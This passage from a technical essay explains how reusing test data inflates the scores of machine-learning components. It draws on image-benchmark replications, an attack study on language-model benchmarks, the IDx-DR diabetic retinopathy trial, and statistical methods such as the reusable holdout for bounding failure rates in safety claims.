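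Recht and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The later models would also have kept their lead if reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The comparison also depends on how the loss is measured. The best CIFAR-10 model lost far fewer percentage points than the older method, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's nearly doubled. For someone who has to support a limit on the failure rate, the near-tripling is the relevant figure, whatever caused it.

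Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a cause for most of the ImageNet drop. With only ten workers per image, some images scored high by luck. This was more common among the new candidates, which were harder on average because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the confusing images from the original set. Matching the scores therefore produced a harder test set. Recht and colleagues had measured average recognition rates of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, but when Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, they measured 85.2% and 80.7%. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Reuse may account for part of that remainder.

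The same bias could affect a plant that replaces its test photographs. If one inspector grades each new photograph once, and the team matches the new set to the old one by those grades, the two sets can have similar grades and still differ in difficulty.

### Ordinary tuning and deliberate attacks

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the effect of reuse. They trained 36,000 models on five sets of images and text. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the best version once by its results on a separate validation set and once by its results on the test set, then compared the test accuracy of the two.

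On CIFAR-10, picking the model version by its test-set accuracy raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, depending on the type of model. In almost half the runs, both methods picked the same version. On a much smaller dataset, where models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the models barely changed in either case.

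Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm when researchers only want to know which model is best. A safety claim depends on the failure rate itself, so an unchanged ranking does little to support it. Their experiment was also less adaptive than the loop of data definition and evaluation, in which developers study each failure and respond to it. They drew the 30 settings at random rather than using earlier results to choose later ones, and they acknowledge that a more adaptive search could produce larger gaps.

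The kind of feedback a test gives also affects the risk of overfitting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, report that a study of more than one hundred competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. A common explanation is that competitors respond mainly to clear improvements in a single overall score, which reveals little about the test data. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a test reports several scores, because many more versions can then be the best on at least one of them.

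To measure the effect, they attacked four collections of tests for language models. Their program submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the feedback to build a final combination.

| Feedback to the attacker | Gap between reused and fresh test data | Attacks that falsely took first place |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score only | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Separate scores for each task, for any version not beaten on every task | 8.4 points | 95% |

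The figures are averages over the four collections, and only a tenth of the attacks produced a larger gap. No ordinary team would submit up to 32,768 versions to exploit a test, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. But a table of results by lighting, altitude or type of pedestrian is this kind of feedback. Developers need such tables to find weak conditions, as the backlit pipes and SMIRK's construction worker showed, but they can produce the tables from development data and keep the final test for a single decision.

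### One test of a locked system

Medical regulators often expect developers to make a claim first and then test it once. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports such a trial of IDx-DR. This software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. It decides by itself whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist.

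The trial's single target event was more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. The patients were at least 22 years old, had diabetes, and had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as lasting vision loss. Staff at ten primary care practices took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded these by majority vote to provide the correct answers.

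Before the trial began, an outside firm locked the software and its decision threshold. The firm also held the images and results, so the manufacturer could not see or change anything until the end. Nobody analysed the results partway through. Of the 900 patients who enrolled, 819 had both a grade from the readers and a result from the software.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Rate the trial had to rule out | Goal |
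|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flagged (sensitivity) | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Patients without it whom the software cleared (specificity) | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals. Its estimated sensitivity of 87.2% was above the 85% goal, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial supports only a sensitivity above 81.8%, or a miss rate of at most 18.2%. With the same estimate, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to show with the same confidence that sensitivity exceeds 85%. The trial's formal test was against a sensitivity of 75%, which the result clearly ruled out.

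Patients without usable results could have distorted these figures. The software rejected the photographs of 33 patients whom the readers could grade, and ten of these had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity falls to about 83%. Another 40 patients had no complete grade from the readers. In the worst case, where the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity would be 80.7%, and its interval would still lie above 75%. Nearly half of the patients without usable results had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not assess, compared with a tenth of the others, so they were not a random selection.

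Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough patients with the disease. Of the 319 patients recruited this way, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. The protocol allowed for this step, and the statistician who started it could not see the software's results. The researchers adjusted specificity for the changed mix of patients but did not adjust sensitivity. If the extra patients had more severe disease that was easier to detect, the software would miss a larger share of cases among ordinary patients than it did in the trial.

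An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to more demanding reference pictures, less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients. As with the rebuilt image tests, a change in the data can explain much of the difference, but the trial was not designed to isolate any effect of earlier tuning.

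The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the software for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, a group that closely matches the trial's participants. The trial therefore shows how a developer can derive a scope of assurance from a single test. It did not establish how the system would perform with other staff, cameras and patients.

### The same software in other clinics

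In the trial, the system, which according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* is now called LumineticsCore, rejected the photographs of 4% of patients as unusable. The share was higher in later studies. It was 10% in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, 15% in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, and 28% of patients with all four required photographs in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*. The clinic in that last study also had patients with missing photographs, so it could use the software's results for only two thirds of the 1,716 people it had examined.

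Staff in the trial retook poor photographs and used eye drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of the patients. A clinic that does less of this will probably have more photographs rejected. Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the patient then needs another examination. A clinic that plans for a 4% rejection rate and gets 28% will therefore need many more specialist appointments.

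The software's accuracy varied with how researchers determined the correct answer. In the study with 15% unusable photographs, it cleared 795 patients and two specialists agreed every time, so the 95% upper bound on the share of wrongly cleared patients is about 0.4%. But the specialists looked at the same photographs as the software, and some disease is hard to see in photographs. In the 2018 trial, scans of retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the expert readers had found only six of these cases in the photographs.

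The effect of the definition is even clearer in a Dutch study, where the software's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. A developer who could choose the scheme after the test could report 91% without improving the software. Abràmoff and colleagues prevented this by defining the disease in their protocol.

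High sensitivity can also come with lower specificity. In the study with 10% unusable photographs, the software caught 141 of 142 patients who needed a referral, but it also flagged 191 of the 616 who did not need one. Its specificity was about 69%, compared with 90.7% in the trial.

### What the remedies cost

The IDx-DR trial used a sealed final test set, which is hidden from developers and used only once. Developers who have plenty of data lose little by sealing some of it. If the component fails, however, they need a new set for the next attempt, or they have to reuse the old one and correct for the reuse.

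A secret test set also gradually becomes less useful if its owners keep reporting scores on it. ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning for AI systems, kept 100 tasks secret. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The verification data in a safety case similarly become less useful each time independent testers describe a component's failures and developers use that description to improve the component.

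A test set becomes less reliable as developers learn more from it. Dwork and colleagues show that if developers receive k yes-or-no answers from a test set, those answers can lead them to at most 2ᵏ different versions of the component. Correcting for that many versions keeps the statistical guarantee valid, provided nothing else the developers used depends on the test data.

Suppose a team may test up to twenty versions of a component, and the testers reveal only whether each one passed. If the team stops at the first pass, every earlier version must have failed, so there is only one possible version in each round, or twenty in total. The same 597 cases can then be used in every round. If the team continues after a pass, perhaps to make the component faster, the possible sequences of passes and failures can lead to 2²⁰ − 1 versions, or about a million.

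| Way of testing up to twenty versions against a 1% limit | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Choose a version on other data and test only that one | 299 |
| Reuse one secret set, reveal only pass or fail, stop at the first pass | 597 |
| Reuse one secret set, reveal only pass or fail, continue after a pass | 1,678 |
| Collect fresh data for each version, with correction | 11,940 |

The savings from reuse are large, but developers who are told only that a component failed don't know what to fix, so they need separate data for diagnosis. A component with a true failure rate of 0.1% would also have only a 19% chance of completing 1,678 tests without a failure.

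Researchers have developed this idea for systems that change often. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies it to AI agents that modify themselves. The evaluators tell the agents only whether a change was accepted, and divide the permitted error among all possible histories of such decisions. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) does something similar for medical software, where good test data are scarce. Its method uses the similarity between successive versions to approve more acceptable changes than earlier methods did.

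Using fresh data for every version means collecting the most data, but it lets developers examine every failure in detail because they won't use the same cases to judge the next version. The tests still need the correction for repeated testing, since twenty tests give a bad component twenty chances to pass by luck, even on fresh data.

Dwork and colleagues offer another option, the reusable holdout. Developers never see the holdout set and must ask a program how accurate a version is. The program compares the version's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout set. If the two are close, within about four percentage points in the experiment, it returns the training accuracy. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. With the random records, this prevented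 the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the method still found a good classifier.

The method makes answers less precise, and an answer that can be off by four points cannot be used to check a 1% limit. The mathematical guarantee also requires a lot of data. The formula in the proof gives about 1.1 million holdout cases for twenty questions, an error of at most ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used only 10,000 in their experiment, and they say they set the parameters below what the proof requires.

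### When the target event is rare

The developers of the pump's leak detector had 12 recorded seal leaks. The next table shows what they could claim if the component they finally accepted detected every leak in its test. The bounds have 95% confidence over all the rounds together.

| Use of the 12 leaks | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| One sealed test on all 12 | 22% |
| Up to three versions on the same 12, pass or fail only | 29% |
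| Up to 20 versions on the same 12, pass or fail only | 39% |
| Up to three versions, with four new leaks for each | 64% |

Using fresh leaks for each round is the worst choice here because each test becomes too small to establish much. Twelve cases are also too few for the reusable holdout. The Ladder, a simpler method from *The Ladder* (2015), reveals a new score only when a version clearly beats the previous best. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that it can overfit severely when the sample is small.

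That leaves a single sealed test, or a few rounds in which the developers learn only whether the component passed. They can tune the component on simulated leaks and other faults. To test for false alarms, they can collect fresh data for every round.

Keeping the leak data sealed may be hard because engineers at the plant remember the leaks and probably used that knowledge to choose the sensors and attributes. If so, even the 22% is too optimistic. The team could instead freeze the component and test it on later leaks, but at one leak a year, collecting another 12 would take 12 years.

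The eye-screening trial found more cases by recruiting patients at higher risk. A plant could similarly shorten the wait by running the frozen component on many pumps with old seals or heavy loads. The developers would then have to show that leaks in those pumps begin in the same way as leaks in the pump they want to protect.
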